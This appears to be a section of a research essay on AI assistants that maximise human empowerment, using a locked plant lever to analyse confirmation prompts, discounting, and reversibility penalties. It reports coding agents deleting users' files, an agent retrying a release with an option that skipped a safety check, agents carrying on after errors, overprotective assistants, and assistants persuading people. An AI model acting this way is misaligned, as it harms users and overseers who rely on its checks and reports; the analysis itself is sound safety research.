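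Anthropic's rates also show that the confirmation result is sensitive to how often the operator notices a mistake. Suppose the operator gives a wrong order 10 per cent of the time, always confirms a correct order, and notices only some of the wrong ones when asked. With the same discount of 0.99, asking once is worthwhile only if the operator catches more than about 10 per cent of the wrong orders. At 13.6 per cent, asking raises the capability from 0.891 to 0.894, a small fraction of the improvement in the original example. At 5 per cent, asking lowers the capability to 0.886, so the assistant would not ask. These numbers are only an illustration, because the testers were judging an agent's commands and not their own.

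Dropping the confirmation question would make sense for ventilation speeds but not for the lever. A prompt that stops one accidental explosion in 20 is worth a step of delay, but the calculation cannot give an explosion more weight than a wrong fan speed. Asking about every fan speed also makes the operator less likely to read the prompt about the lever. Heitzig and Potham allow for a human model in which a person's accuracy depends on the circumstances. An assistant with such a model could ask less often so that people read its questions.

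Anthropic replaced most confirmation prompts with a classifier, a second language model that reviews each risky-looking action and blocks the ones it judges dangerous. It stopped 89 per cent of the commands shown to the testers. An earlier version missed 17 per cent of a harder set of 52 actions that went beyond what real users had authorised. Anthropic concedes in its engineering post that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The classifier mainly struggled to judge whether the user had really agreed to an action, and an assistant designed not to infer what people want would have even less information for making that judgement.

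### Deleted files and skipped checks

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, and 39 per cent of that group involved deletion. In cases where they could tell whether the user recovered, 40 per cent were at least partly unrecoverable. The reports show how the safeguards failed, but not how often agents delete files, because people mostly report things that go wrong.

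In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, which that character stands for on many systems. In another, a user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. The user removed the protection because it blocked a useful task, and an assistant that maximises a person's options would remove it for the same reason.

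The user's review of requests played a part in 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do, so approving an ordinary-looking set-up script also authorised whatever the script contained. Zhong and colleagues propose a file system that holds an agent's changes for review at the end of the session and requires advance approval only for sensitive access.

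Anthropic's engineering post describes similar cases from inside the company. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code repository, and the agent also tried to delete the copies on the shared server. In another case, a safety check stopped an agent from releasing software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. It did this to finish its task, and it had no reward for increasing anyone's power.

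The language model was a cause in 168 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, usually because it took an action the user had not intended, so most of these losses did not begin with a slip by the user. In a capacity calculation, the user's instruction is the action, and the agent's misunderstanding of it is noise added afterwards, like the faulty wiring in the box of lamps. An assistant that maximises capacity could therefore gain from an approval step that catches its own errors, if its model of the world includes them. Including them may be difficult, because in 68 per cent of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. An assistant that estimated its error rate from its own account of events would set the rate far too low and treat the approval step only as a delay.

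## Whether valuing future options keeps dangerous levers locked

Unlocking the lever never lowers the operator's capacity at that moment, but an assistant could also count how much power the operator will have tomorrow and next year. An operator who has destroyed the plant will have none. Defenders of human empowerment often rely on this point. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Death and ruin destroy a person's future options.
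2. The assistant values the person's future options.
3. Therefore the assistant will not hand over anything that leads to ruin.

### The case for the long view

The first premise follows from how empowerment is measured. Salge and Polani point out that designers do not have to add a penalty for death, because a dead or broken agent already has zero empowerment, and falling empowerment can be a sign that death or breakage is near. In *Empowering robots for ethical behavior* (2017), a news release about their work, Polani describes keeping a human safe in terms of increasing that human's empowerment.

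Salge and Polani imagine a robot that can prevent the destruction of every robot on Earth only by scratching one person. A strict reading of Asimov's laws forbids the scratch. A robot that maximised human empowerment over a long enough horizon might accept it, because the surviving robots would save many people from worse injuries. Salge and Polani conjecture that such a robot would also protect itself and respond to people's commands, since both add to what people can do later.

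Jacob Cannell makes the broadest version of the argument in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), an essay on an online forum. Health, money, knowledge and a long life help with almost any goal, so he thinks a safe AI needs no detailed model of human values and can simply empower people. Someone about to die has almost no empowerment, so the AI would try to keep them alive. In the discussion below the essay, Cannell puts the idea roughly as

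$$\lim_{g\to 1} f\Big(\sum_t g^t P(w_t)\Big)\approx f\Big(\sum_t g^t V(w_t)\Big)$$

Here *w_t* is the state of the world at time *t*, *P* is the person's power in that state, *V* is how good the state is by the person's own values, and *f* is a planner that picks the best course of action. The discount *g* sets the weight of each period relative to the one before. As *g* approaches 1, the planner weights the distant future almost as heavily as the present, and planning for the person's power becomes nearly the same as planning for what they value. Cannell claims this for a wide class of values and accepts that it fails for someone who would rather not exist.

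The conclusion does not follow from the two premises without a third about what the person will do. An unlocked lever does no damage until somebody pulls it, so unlocking it lowers the assistant's estimate of future options only to the extent that the assistant expects somebody to pull it.

The assistant also has to predict which states the operator will actually reach and add up the empowerment in each of them. A longer horizon inside the capacity formula does not help, because the formula takes the best case over everything the operator could do, including leaving the lever alone.

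### When unlocking pays

Suppose the operator makes one choice per period and pulls an unlocked lever with probability *q* each time. With the lever locked, the operator has 3 bits in every period, and the discounted total is 3/(1 − *g*). With it unlocked, the operator has 3.17 bits in every period until the plant is destroyed, and zero afterwards. The chance of surviving from one period to the next is 1 − *q*, so the total is

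$$\frac{3.17}{1-g(1-q)}$$

Unlocking gives the higher total when

$$q<\frac{0.17}{3}\cdot\frac{1-g}{g}$$

At a discount of 0.99, the threshold is 0.057 per cent, or about one pull in 1,750 periods. At 0.9 it is 0.63 per cent, or one in 159. If an operator catches the lever by accident once in 100 presses, the accident rate is above both thresholds, so either assistant would leave the lever locked. The argument succeeds here, because an assistant that scored only the present moment would have unlocked it. If the accident happens once in 1,000 presses, the assistant with a discount of 0.99 still leaves the lever locked, but the one with 0.9 unlocks it.

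The general rule replaces 0.17/3 with the gain from unlocking divided by the empowerment the person already has. The table gives the highest probability of the lever being pulled at which the assistant would still unlock it.

| What unlocking does | Bits before and after | *g* = 0.9 | *g* = 0.99 | *g* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the lever to eight settings | 3 → 3.17 | 0.63% | 0.057% | 0.0057% |
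| Adds the lever to two settings | 1 → 1.58 | 6.5% | 0.59% | 0.059% |
| Raises eight settings to 64, one of them fatal | 3 → 6 | 11.1% | 1.0% | 0.10% |

The panel with 64 settings resembles many real permissions. An administrator's password, for example, gives access to dozens of useful functions and one that wipes the server. With a discount factor of 0.99, the assistant would give that password to someone who accidentally wipes the server once in every 100 uses.

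The row with two settings shows that the assistant takes larger risks for people who have fewer options. If the operator has only one working setting, their empowerment is already zero and ruin cannot reduce it, so the assistant unlocks the lever whatever *q* is.

The thresholds allow only a small risk per period, but that risk builds up over time. If the operator pulls the lever with a probability of 0.05 per cent per period, the assistant with a discount of 0.99 unlocks it. The operator then has a 39 per cent chance of destroying the plant within 1,000 periods. A discount of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1 per cent chance in each period that the plant closes for some unrelated reason. On that reading, the assistant accepts up to a 5.4 per cent chance that the operator destroys the plant before it would have closed anyway. This limit is the same for every discount, because an assistant that looks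 further ahead tolerates a smaller risk per period over more periods. For the panel with 64 settings, the limit is 50 per cent.

A known end date weakens the protection further. Cannell acknowledges that death limits how far ahead people's empowerment extends, although he expects technology to remove the limit eventually. Suppose the plant will close on a fixed date and the assistant gives every period until then equal weight. The threshold is 0.11 per cent with 100 periods left, 1.2 per cent with ten left and 10.7 per cent with two left. In the last period the assistant unlocks the lever for anyone, because there are no later options to lose.

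In practice, designers may find it hard to make an assistant give weight to the long term. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, warns that training for short-term user satisfaction may encourage behaviour that reduces people's power in the long run. The study did not cover dangerous controls, but the same pressure would push an assistant towards the left-hand column of the table.

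### What the assistant expects the person to do

The decision depends on *q*, which comes from the human model. If the assistant assumes a perfectly careful operator, *q* is zero and the assistant always unlocks the lever. If it assumes that the operator presses things at random, *q* is one in nine and the assistant leaves the lever locked unless its discount is below about 0.34.

Between these extremes, small changes to the model reverse the decision. One example uses the menu-size result's model of an error-prone person, with *β* set to 3 (a larger *β* means fewer mistakes). The operator values one speed at 1 and the others at 0. The designers then have to specify how bad the operator thinks destroying the plant would be.

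| Human model | Pull probability | *g* = 0.9 | *g* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random presses | 11.1% | Locked | Locked |
| *β* = 3, destruction valued at 0 | 3.6% | Locked | Locked |
| *β* = 3, destruction valued at −1 | 0.18% | Unlocked | Locked |
| *β* = 3, destruction valued at −2 | 0.009% | Unlocked | Unlocked |
| Perfectly careful | 0 | Unlocked | Unlocked |

The more strongly the model assumes that people want to avoid disaster, the more willing the assistant is to give them the means of causing one. This is sensible if the model is right, but it means that an assistant designed not to infer what people want still needs an estimate of how much they dislike the worst outcomes.

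The game companion that Salge and Polani describe shows the same sensitivity. In one simulation, the player could kill the companion with an arrow. The companion maximised its own empowerment and assumed that the player was equally likely to take any action, so it avoided the line of fire and tended to keep away from the player. The game's researchers then added a "trust" assumption, that the player would never choose an action that destroyed all the companion's empowerment, which made the companion less inclined to flee. In the control room, the same assumption sets *q* to zero and unlocks the lever.

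The human model also affects whether a lever counts as locked. Cannell notes that anyone could, in principle, gain control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency today by typing a fairly short string of characters. Nobody can work out the right string, but a capacity formula that allows every possible sequence of key presses counts the money as already under the person's control. It would also count a lever behind an unknown passcode as available if the horizon were long enough to type the code. Cannell's remedy is to count only the actions a person could feasibly work out, which requires a model of the person.

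In an online exchange about AI systems that empower people, a critic named fences at the top of stairs, restrictions on dangerous drugs, and electrical sockets that keep fingers away from live wires. Like locks on dangerous levers, these safeguards each remove an option, yet people accept them. The defender of empowerment replied that injury and addiction remove far more options than the safeguards do, so an assistant that plans far ahead would keep the safeguards.

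The critic answered that this reply needs a model of human irrationality. Perfectly rational people would not fall down the stairs or touch the wires, so an assistant that assumed rationality would see no benefit in the fence. The critic also thought that modelling irrationality was ill-posed and contained most of the difficulty of building a safe AI. The defender disagreed and gave the example of a child who does not understand what the fence is for. The defender argued that the assistant should calculate the child's empowerment using its own better knowledge of the world, and so keep the fence.

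The critic seems right that the assistant needs a model of human error. The assistant can use its better knowledge of the world to work out that a fall would injure the child, but to conclude that the child might fall, it has to predict how someone without that knowledge will behave. The model may not have to be as deep as the critic suggests, though. Accident statistics would be enough to justify a stair fence, without any theory of why children fall. Statistics are less useful for a lever that few people have been allowed to use.

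### Expecting the means of harm to go unused

Heitzig and Potham expect an assistant that maximises goal-attainment power to give someone the means of self-harm only if it believes the person will most probably not use them. They present this as a hypothesis "without formal analysis", alongside other behaviour they expect to emerge.

For the control room, the missing analysis is short. Their objective does not simply add up a person's power over time. It gives extra weight to periods in which the person has very little, through two parameters, *ξ* for inequality between people and *η* for inequality over time. If the product of the two is 1, each period adds a cost of 2^(−*I*) for a person with *I* bits of power. The cost is 1/8 with the lever locked, 1/9 with it unlocked, and 1 after the operator has destroyed the plant. The assistant then unlocks the lever when

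$$q<\frac{1/8-1/9}{1-1/8}\cdot\frac{1-g}{g}=\frac{1}{63}\cdot\frac{1-g}{g}$$

At a discount of 0.99, this is about one pull in 6,200 periods, compared with one in 1,750 for the plain sum. If the product of the parameters is 2, it is about one in 29,700. "Most probably" therefore understates how sure the assistant would have to be. The calculation supports their hypothesis as long as the assistant knows *q*.

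This result is weakened by the assistant's "soft" maximising, which means it usually picks the better action but sometimes picks a worse one. The parameter *β_r* controls how often. Heitzig and Potham include this because the power metric will miss some important things, and an assistant that pursued that metric without restraint could do damage. Suppose the product of the inequality parameters is 1, the discount is 0.99, and the operator pulls the lever once in 100 periods. Leaving the lever locked is then clearly better, but an assistant with *β_r* = 1 still has an 18 per cent chance of unlocking it in a single decision. At *β_r* = 5 the chance is 0.06 per cent.

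Their human model could also make the assistant much more cautious. When they calculate one person's capability, they average other people's behaviour over all the goals those people might have. Suppose the assistant predicts the operator's behaviour in the same way, with each of the nine plant states as an equally likely goal. It then expects even an operator who never slips to destroy the plant on purpose in one period out of nine, so it keeps the lever locked. The same list of goals that made the lever count as power leads to this suspicion, and the assistant would be just as suspicious of someone who wanted a kitchen knife.

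### Estimating a very small risk

An assistant that starts with no prior estimate of *q* cannot safely learn it by watching the operator. Even if the operator never pulls the lever, its designers need about 5,200 periods of observation, or 14 years at one period a day, to be 95 per cent sure that *q* is below the 0.057 per cent threshold. The lever has to stay unlocked throughout. If the true probability is exactly at the threshold, there is a 95 per cent chance that the operator destroys the plant before the test ends.

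An assistant that uses the observed frequency makes a worse mistake, because it estimates *q* as zero until the first pull, after which there are no more pulls.

Data from similar controls would help, but people's behaviour varies. Suppose an operator has a 0.01 per cent chance of pulling the lever in an ordinary period and a 10 per cent chance in a bad one, perhaps after a night without sleep. If one period in 100 is bad, the average is 0.11 per cent, so an assistant with a discount of 0.99 should leave the lever locked. An assistant that has seen only ordinary periods would unlock it. Heitzig and Potham suggest a human model that mixes habit with imperfect deliberate choice and lets accuracy depend on the situation. Such a model could represent bad nights, and an assistant that recognised one could lock the panel until morning. It could not withdraw a password or a set of instructions in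 the same way, because the person would still remember them.

Another problem arises if most operators would never pull the lever, a few would pull it at the first opportunity, and the assistant cannot tell which are which. At a discount of 0.99, unlocking gives the higher expected total if fewer than 5.4 per cent of operators would pull the lever. Across 10,000 similar control rooms, the assistant would unlock every lever even if it expected to lose 500 plants, because the small gains for the careful operators together outweigh the total loss for the others.

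Training could also push these errors in one direction. An assistant that believes *q* is zero expects a total of 317 bits from an unlocked panel and 300 from a locked one, so training that favours world models that predict high scores will tend to produce a low estimate of *q*. Heitzig and Potham warn about this kind of "wishful thinking" and consider the human model especially vulnerable to it. They call for independent teams to look for such faults in the whole approach.

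Designers could add a safety margin, for example by multiplying every estimate of *q* by 100. This would protect the plant but also make the assistant more likely to stop people from doing things they have good reason to do.

### Too much protection

An assistant that values future options may keep people away from dangers they would choose to accept. In *Empowering robots for ethical behavior*, Salge says people do not want to be "oppressively protected by robots" and should instead have robots that maintain their empowerment. He treats protecting people and maintaining their empowerment as different aims, but with a long horizon they can lead to the same behaviour, because any activity that might kill someone puts all their later empowerment at risk.

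The lever calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a person has eight safe pastimes and a ninth, mountain climbing. They climb in one period out of ten, and each climb has a one in 1,000 chance of killing them, so *q* is 0.01 per cent. An assistant with a discount of 0.99 lets them go, but one with a discount of 0.999 would stop them if it could. Someone who climbs every second period has a *q* of 0.05 per cent, the same as an operator who pulls the lever once in 2,000 periods. Whatever its discount, the assistant has to treat this climber and the operator alike, because the score does not reflect that one loves climbing and the other pulled the lever by mistake.

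As *g* approaches 1, where Cannell's argument is strongest, the risk the assistant tolerates approaches zero. It would then block any activity that could kill the person, unless the activity also made a longer life more likely. Cannell's formula implies that people who valued their own future that highly would agree with the assistant, but few people live as if they value it that much.

Commenters on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* point out that people sometimes give up options to commit to a decision. Tourists pay to travel to the deep ocean in a small submarine, where they can do very little, and environmental protesters volunteer to be tied to a tree. One commenter also cites the landing game in which an assistant with too much weight on empowerment hovered and kept the player from landing.

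Cannell replies that the landing game is too short to test his claim. A real spacecraft has limited fuel, so it will crash if it hovers too long, and the pilot can do far more after a safe landing. This is a good answer for the lander, but it doesn't apply to the tourists, who can stay on dry land as long as they like. Cannell argues that the tourists are exchanging one kind of power for another, because they spend money but gain knowledge and a story that may impress other people. That describes some tourists, but others just want to see the bottom of the sea.

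A short planning horizon can also make an assistant overprotective. Cannell describes a grid-world experiment from *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, by Franzmeyer and colleagues, in which an assistant tries to keep as many places as possible within another agent's reach. When the reward was at the end of a narrow tunnel, an assistant with a short horizon blocked the entrance because the other agent would have had fewer places to go once inside. With a longer horizon, the assistant moved aside. More foresight helped here because the tunnel led somewhere useful and entering it was not dangerous, but it has the opposite effect for the climber.

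Money raises the same problem without any physical danger. Several commenters object that the assistant would want people to build up resources and never spend them. Cannell agrees that it would favour saving. He suggests giving the assistant the same discount as the person, or using learned human values for short-term decisions and empowerment for long-term ones, and says that this is why his title includes the word "almost". Another commenter doubts that it is easy to choose how far ahead the assistant should measure empowerment. If the cutoff is too short, the assistant is short-sighted, and if it is too long, it never lets the person spend their money.

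Using learned values would probably improve the decisions about climbing and submarines, but it would also require the assistant to infer people's goals, which human-empowerment objectives were meant to avoid. A mistake in these cases could be fatal. An assistant that wrongly concluded that someone enjoyed taking risks would unlock levers it should keep locked.

The hardest disagreement in the discussion concerns a person who decides, after a long life and much thought, that they want to die. Cannell accepts that an assistant that maximised this person's empowerment would never agree, and he considers this a point in its favour. He imagines a happy man who becomes suicidal because a cosmic ray causes a brain tumour, and argues that the man's earlier wish to live should count for more. The example is persuasive about illness, where treatment could restore what the person wanted before, but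 it is much less relevant to a settled decision that no illness explains. Another commenter points out that several countries allow euthanasia. The assistant cannot distinguish the two cases because its score falls to zero at death in both.

An assistant can also avoid choosing between locking the lever and accepting the risk by changing how the operator behaves. If training reduces accidental pulls from one in 100 periods to one in 10,000, an assistant with a discount of 0.99 can unlock the lever and gain the extra 0.17 bits. Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to teach people useful skills, but they also list manipulating people's beliefs as a possible effect. Cannell expects that an AI would find it fairly easy to talk people into choices that increase their future power. The score rises both when an operator learns to keep a sleeve away from the handle and when a climber gives up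 the mountains after months of such persuasion.

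## Penalties for irreversible change

An assistant that values the operator's future will still unlock the lever if it expects the operator to leave the lever alone. Designers could instead add a reversibility penalty, which lowers the assistant's score whenever earlier states or options become unreachable. Researchers developed these penalties for a related problem. A robot whose only task is to carry a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase, and its designers cannot list every object it should leave intact. The penalty gives the robot a reason to avoid breaking the vase even if nobody thought to list it.

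### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, build such a penalty from a baseline, which is the state the agent compares the present one with, and a measure of the difference between the two. Their measure starts from how easily the agent could get from one state *x* to another state *y*:

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\,\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}$$

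Here *N* is the number of steps the journey takes under a plan *π*, and *γᵣ* is a discount for distance. If *γᵣ* is 1, distance doesn't matter and *R* is the probability of ever arriving. Relative reachability is the average loss across all states:

$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\big)$$

where *s* is the present state and *s′* the baseline.

A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a grid where a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent could push the box into a corner, where it would stick, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the side. Neither push was exactly reversible, because the agent ended up on the other side of the box. Both therefore received the maximum penalty, and the agent took the short route. With relative reachability, the agent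 took the longer route, because a box in the corner makes more states unreachable.

For the control room, suppose the designers distinguish nine plant states, one for each of the eight fan speeds and one for the wreck. A state counts as reachable if the operator and the assistant could bring it about together. (The published formula considers only the agent's own actions and treats other people as part of the environment.) With *γᵣ* at 1, pulling the lever makes eight of the nine states unreachable, which gives a penalty of 8/9, or 0.89. Permanently losing one fan speed gives a penalty of 1/9, or 0.11.

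This penalty also counts losses that don't reduce empowerment. If the assistant permanently replaced speed 3 with a new speed, the operator would lose speed 3 but still have 3 bits of empowerment. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point with an agent that swaps a dish of sushi for a vase. The swap can leave empowerment unchanged even though one of the two objects is gone.

### Attainable utility preservation

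Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure what an agent could achieve instead of where it could go. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions that it does not pursue. For each one, *Q* is the total discounted reward the agent could collect if it took a certain action now and then pursued that reward as well as possible. The penalty compares an action *a* with doing nothing, written ∅:

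$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

The agent then maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where *R* is the reward for its task and *λ* is the weight of the penalty.

The auxiliary rewards can be random. Breaking something tends to make many goals harder, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often protect the goal its designers should have specified. Turner and colleagues used 30 random reward functions in five small grid worlds and found that as few as five functions could be enough. Their full method avoided the side effect in all five worlds, while relative reachability failed in two.

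One of those failures occurred because relative reachability counts only losses. Attainable utility preservation also counts gains, which discourages an agent from acquiring new abilities. Applying that rule to the operator's abilities would defeat the assistant's purpose, because a ninth fan speed would be penalized as heavily as the lever. Heitzig and Potham point out that both penalties are defined from the agent's perspective and do not measure what people can do. They describe their own goal-attainment measure as a hybrid of the two, applied to humans.

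The weight *λ* is hard to set. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting it during use, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This approach is more useful for small, repeated mistakes than for the lever, which destroys the plant the first time it is pulled.

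### The assistant unlocks and the operator pulls

Unlocking the lever makes no state unreachable. All eight speeds still work, and the assistant can relock the lever at any time, so the relative-reachability penalty for unlocking is zero whatever its weight. Telling the operator a passcode is different, because nobody can make the operator forget it. Pulling the lever is irreversible, but the operator does it, and whether the assistant is penalized for it depends on the baseline.

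Krakovna and colleagues chose their baseline partly to stop agents from interfering with other people's irreversible acts. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. When the baseline was the starting state, the relative-reachability penalty led the agent to take the dish off the belt. Using a world in which the agent had never acted as the baseline prevented this. But with that baseline, the agent collected a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then put the vase back to break, because it would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer a stepwise baseline, introduced by Turner and colleagues, which compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that step.

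| Baseline | Operator pulls the unlocked lever | Operator eats lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Assistant pays | Assistant pays |
| World in which the assistant never acted | Assistant pays | Assistant pays nothing |
| Doing nothing at this step | Assistant pays nothing | Assistant pays nothing |

The baseline in the middle row gives the most sensible answers, because the lever would have stayed locked without the assistant, but it also leads to the broken vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the assistant is usually doing nothing when the operator pulls the lever, so the comparison shows no difference and the assistant receives no penalty. It also received no penalty for unlocking the lever.

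Krakovna and colleagues noticed a similar gap. An agent that puts a vase on the belt receives no penalty at the time, because the vase is still intact, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the damage. They close the gap with inaction rollouts. The agent simulates doing nothing further, both from the state its action produced and from the state it would otherwise be in, and compares reachability at every later step, giving later steps less weight. In the control room, the simulation of the unlocked panel would include the operator's future pulls, so the assistant would be penalized for them when it unlocked the panel. The size of the penalty would depend on how the simulated operator behaved. In the sushi test, the person's behavior was easy to predict because the agent had a perfect simulator and the person ate whatever arrived.

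Attainable utility preservation needs rollouts too. Suppose its only auxiliary reward gives one point for each period the plant runs, and an operator pulls an unlocked lever once in 1,000 periods. The basic formula assumes that after unlocking the panel, the assistant would maximize this reward, so it would lock the panel again at once. The operator would have only one chance to pull the lever, and the scaled penalty is about 0.001. Turner and colleagues' planning agents simulated inaction up to the ninth step before comparing attainable rewards, which would raise the penalty to just under 0.01. Comparing them at every later step, as Krakovna and colleagues do, gives a penalty of about 0.09 at a discount of 0.99.

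The rollouts also penalize caution. Attainable utility preservation counts changes in both directions, so an assistant that has unlocked the panel would be penalized about as much again for locking it. Doing nothing can also be an unsafe baseline. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car on a winding road crashes if the agent does nothing, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in it. Similarly, if the lever's lock opened unless the assistant renewed it every hour, the assistant could let it lapse without penalty.

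### Three places to attach the penalty

Suppose an assistant scores the operator's one-step empowerment and subtracts relative reachability multiplied by a weight. Unlocking the lever gains it 0.17 bits. The designers could attach the penalty to the assistant's own step, to the worst thing the operator could do next, or to what the assistant expects the operator to do. If the operator pulls the lever with probability *q* per period, and each later period counts for *γ* times the one before, the expected penalty is

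$$\frac{8}{9}\cdot\frac{\gamma q}{1-\gamma+\gamma q}$$

The table uses a *γ* of 0.99. The last column shows the smallest weight at which the assistant leaves the lever locked.

| Where the penalty applies | Penalty for unlocking | Weight needed (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own step | 0 | No weight is enough |
| The worst thing the operator could do | 0.889 | 0.19 |
| Expected behaviour, one pull in 100 | 0.442 | 0.38 |
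| Expected behaviour, one pull in 1,000 | 0.080 | 2.1 |
| Expected behaviour, one pull in 10,000 | 0.009 | 19.5 |
| Expected behaviour, no pulls | 0 | No weight is enough |

The main advantage of the worst-case penalty is that it needs no prediction about the operator, but it blocks useful permanent options along with dangerous ones. Suppose a different panel has a switch that permanently replaces the eight old fan speeds with eight quieter ones. Using it would put eight of 16 states out of reach, and the formula does not offset this loss with the speeds gained. At a weight of half a bit, an assistant would withhold both the lever and the switch.

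The worst-case penalty can also fail to discourage unlocking a dangerous lever. If the operator could already wreck the plant with a hammer, the worst case is the same whether the lever is locked or not, so unlocking it adds no penalty. The lever makes the disaster much easier, but a worst-case calculation doesn't account for how easy or likely an outcome is.

A penalty on expected behaviour brings back the pull-probability threshold and the model of human behaviour it depends on. It can also penalise useful options more than dangerous ones, because people rarely pull dangerous levers but readily use permanent options that help them. If the operator would use the switch to quieter fans once in ten periods, the penalty for offering it is 0.45, more than five times the penalty for unlocking a lever that the operator pulls once in 1,000 periods.

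Krakovna and colleagues rely on the task reward to permit useful irreversible acts. An agent told to make an omelette will break the eggs, because the reward outweighs the penalty. A human-empowerment assistant has no such reward, because nobody has told it that the person wants an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to states that people value. This would not distinguish the lever from the switch, because both remove the same eight fan speeds. They differ in what the operator has afterwards, which a measure of losses does not include. The sum of future empowerment handles this pair better, because the operator has 3 bits after using the switch and none after pulling the lever.

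The worst-case penalty therefore seems suitable only for a short list of controls that designers have chosen in advance, where it works much like an absolute ban. For other controls, a penalty on expected behaviour is more reasonable.

### Landing the spacecraft

Many good choices are irreversible, such as selling a house, having children, publishing a book or agreeing to surgery. The critic who raised the landing game in the discussion of Cannell's essay had this in mind, since a spacecraft loses options as it approaches the ground even if the pilot wants to land. Cannell's reply about limited fuel works for the landing game because hovering eventually becomes dangerous too. It doesn't work for selling a house, because the owner can stay there for decades.

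The critic doubted that an assistant could work by switching from protecting a person's options to helping with their goal once it detected that they meant to commit. In the control room, the assistant would have to distinguish an operator who means to pull the lever from one whose sleeve has caught on it, a task better suited to a confirmation step.

A defender of empowerment can reply that being unable to commit is also a lack of power. A seller who could always take their house back would struggle to find a buyer. Heitzig and Potham apply similar reasoning to the assistant's own promises. They prove that, with a perfectly rational person, an assistant that maximises their measure of empowerment never does worse, and usually does better, by binding itself to a policy in advance, because the person can plan around what it will do.

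Empowerment partly supports the reply, because being able to make a permanent choice can raise empowerment, but making one can lower it. Suppose the assistant can add a button that fixes the chosen fan speed forever. The operator can now choose any of the eight speeds temporarily or permanently, so one-step empowerment rises from 3 bits to 4. Once the operator presses the button, empowerment falls to zero permanently. An assistant that adds up future empowerment with a discount factor of 0.99 per period would offer the button only to someone who would press it less often than about once every 297 periods.

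### Waiting for information

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out when to put off an irreversible choice. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when people may later learn more about its value. Henry showed that a planner who replaces uncertain results with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. Economists call the extra benefit of waiting quasi-option value. It is positive only if information that could change the decision will arrive during the wait.

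Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the quieter fans are worth 100 units more than the old ones, and a 40 per cent chance that they are worth 100 less. Switching today is worth 20 units on average. A test next month will show which is true, and waiting a month costs 5 units. An operator who waits, and switches only if the test goes well, can expect

$$0.6\times100-5=55$$

Without a test, waiting a month and then switching anyway would give 15. The quasi-option value is the difference, 40 units.

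The operator has the same options, and therefore the same empowerment, on the day before the test result and the day after it. An assistant that only protects those options has no reason to treat the two days differently. Quasi-option value does distinguish them, because there is nothing more to wait for once the result is known. This answers the landing objection better than limited fuel does, since hovering is worthwhile only while the pilot is still looking for flat ground.

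Heitzig and Potham's reason for delaying an irreversible act is that the person keeps the power to decide for longer. This reason applies whether or not new information is expected. Quasi-option value could justify a waiting period on the lever if new information, such as a second reading from a fire alarm, might arrive in time to change the operator's mind.

Calculating the value exactly requires knowing how much each outcome is worth to the person, which these assistants are designed not to infer. But an assistant could still use the idea, for example by telling the operator that a test result is due next month and letting the operator decide whether to wait.

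### Making the lever reversible

Designers can avoid much of the conflict between giving people more options and keeping them safe by making the dangerous action reversible. Researchers have usually taught learning agents which actions cannot be undone. Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a program could learn this from the order of events. If one state almost always follows another and never precedes it, the change between them is probably irreversible.

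Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, have the agent estimate the probability Φ that it will return to its earlier state within a set number of steps, and subtract *λ*(1 − Φ) from its reward. If an action looks much worse than expected, the program also returns the agent to its previous state. In a grid world with a cliff, the combined method reduced falls by more than 99.8 per cent, and further tests showed that the rollback was critical. The penalty alone would do little about the lever, because an assistant that regularly locked the panel again would learn a high Φ for unlocking it. The rollback requires resetting the world to an earlier state, which is possible in a simulation but not in a real plant.

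In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) tested this method and others on simulated robotic tasks in which they could make mistakes gradually harder to reverse. Without outside resets, almost every kind of learner became trapped more often as mistakes became harder to reverse. One exception planned with a learned model of the world and, once trained, found a way to cross the hazard at speed. In another task, a robot arm moved objects on a table. As the target positions came closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10 to 95 per cent. With a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, the share was zero, although objects fell off the table just as often. This result is partly true by construction, but it shows that a change to the surroundings can keep mistakes reversible even when the agent makes them just as often.

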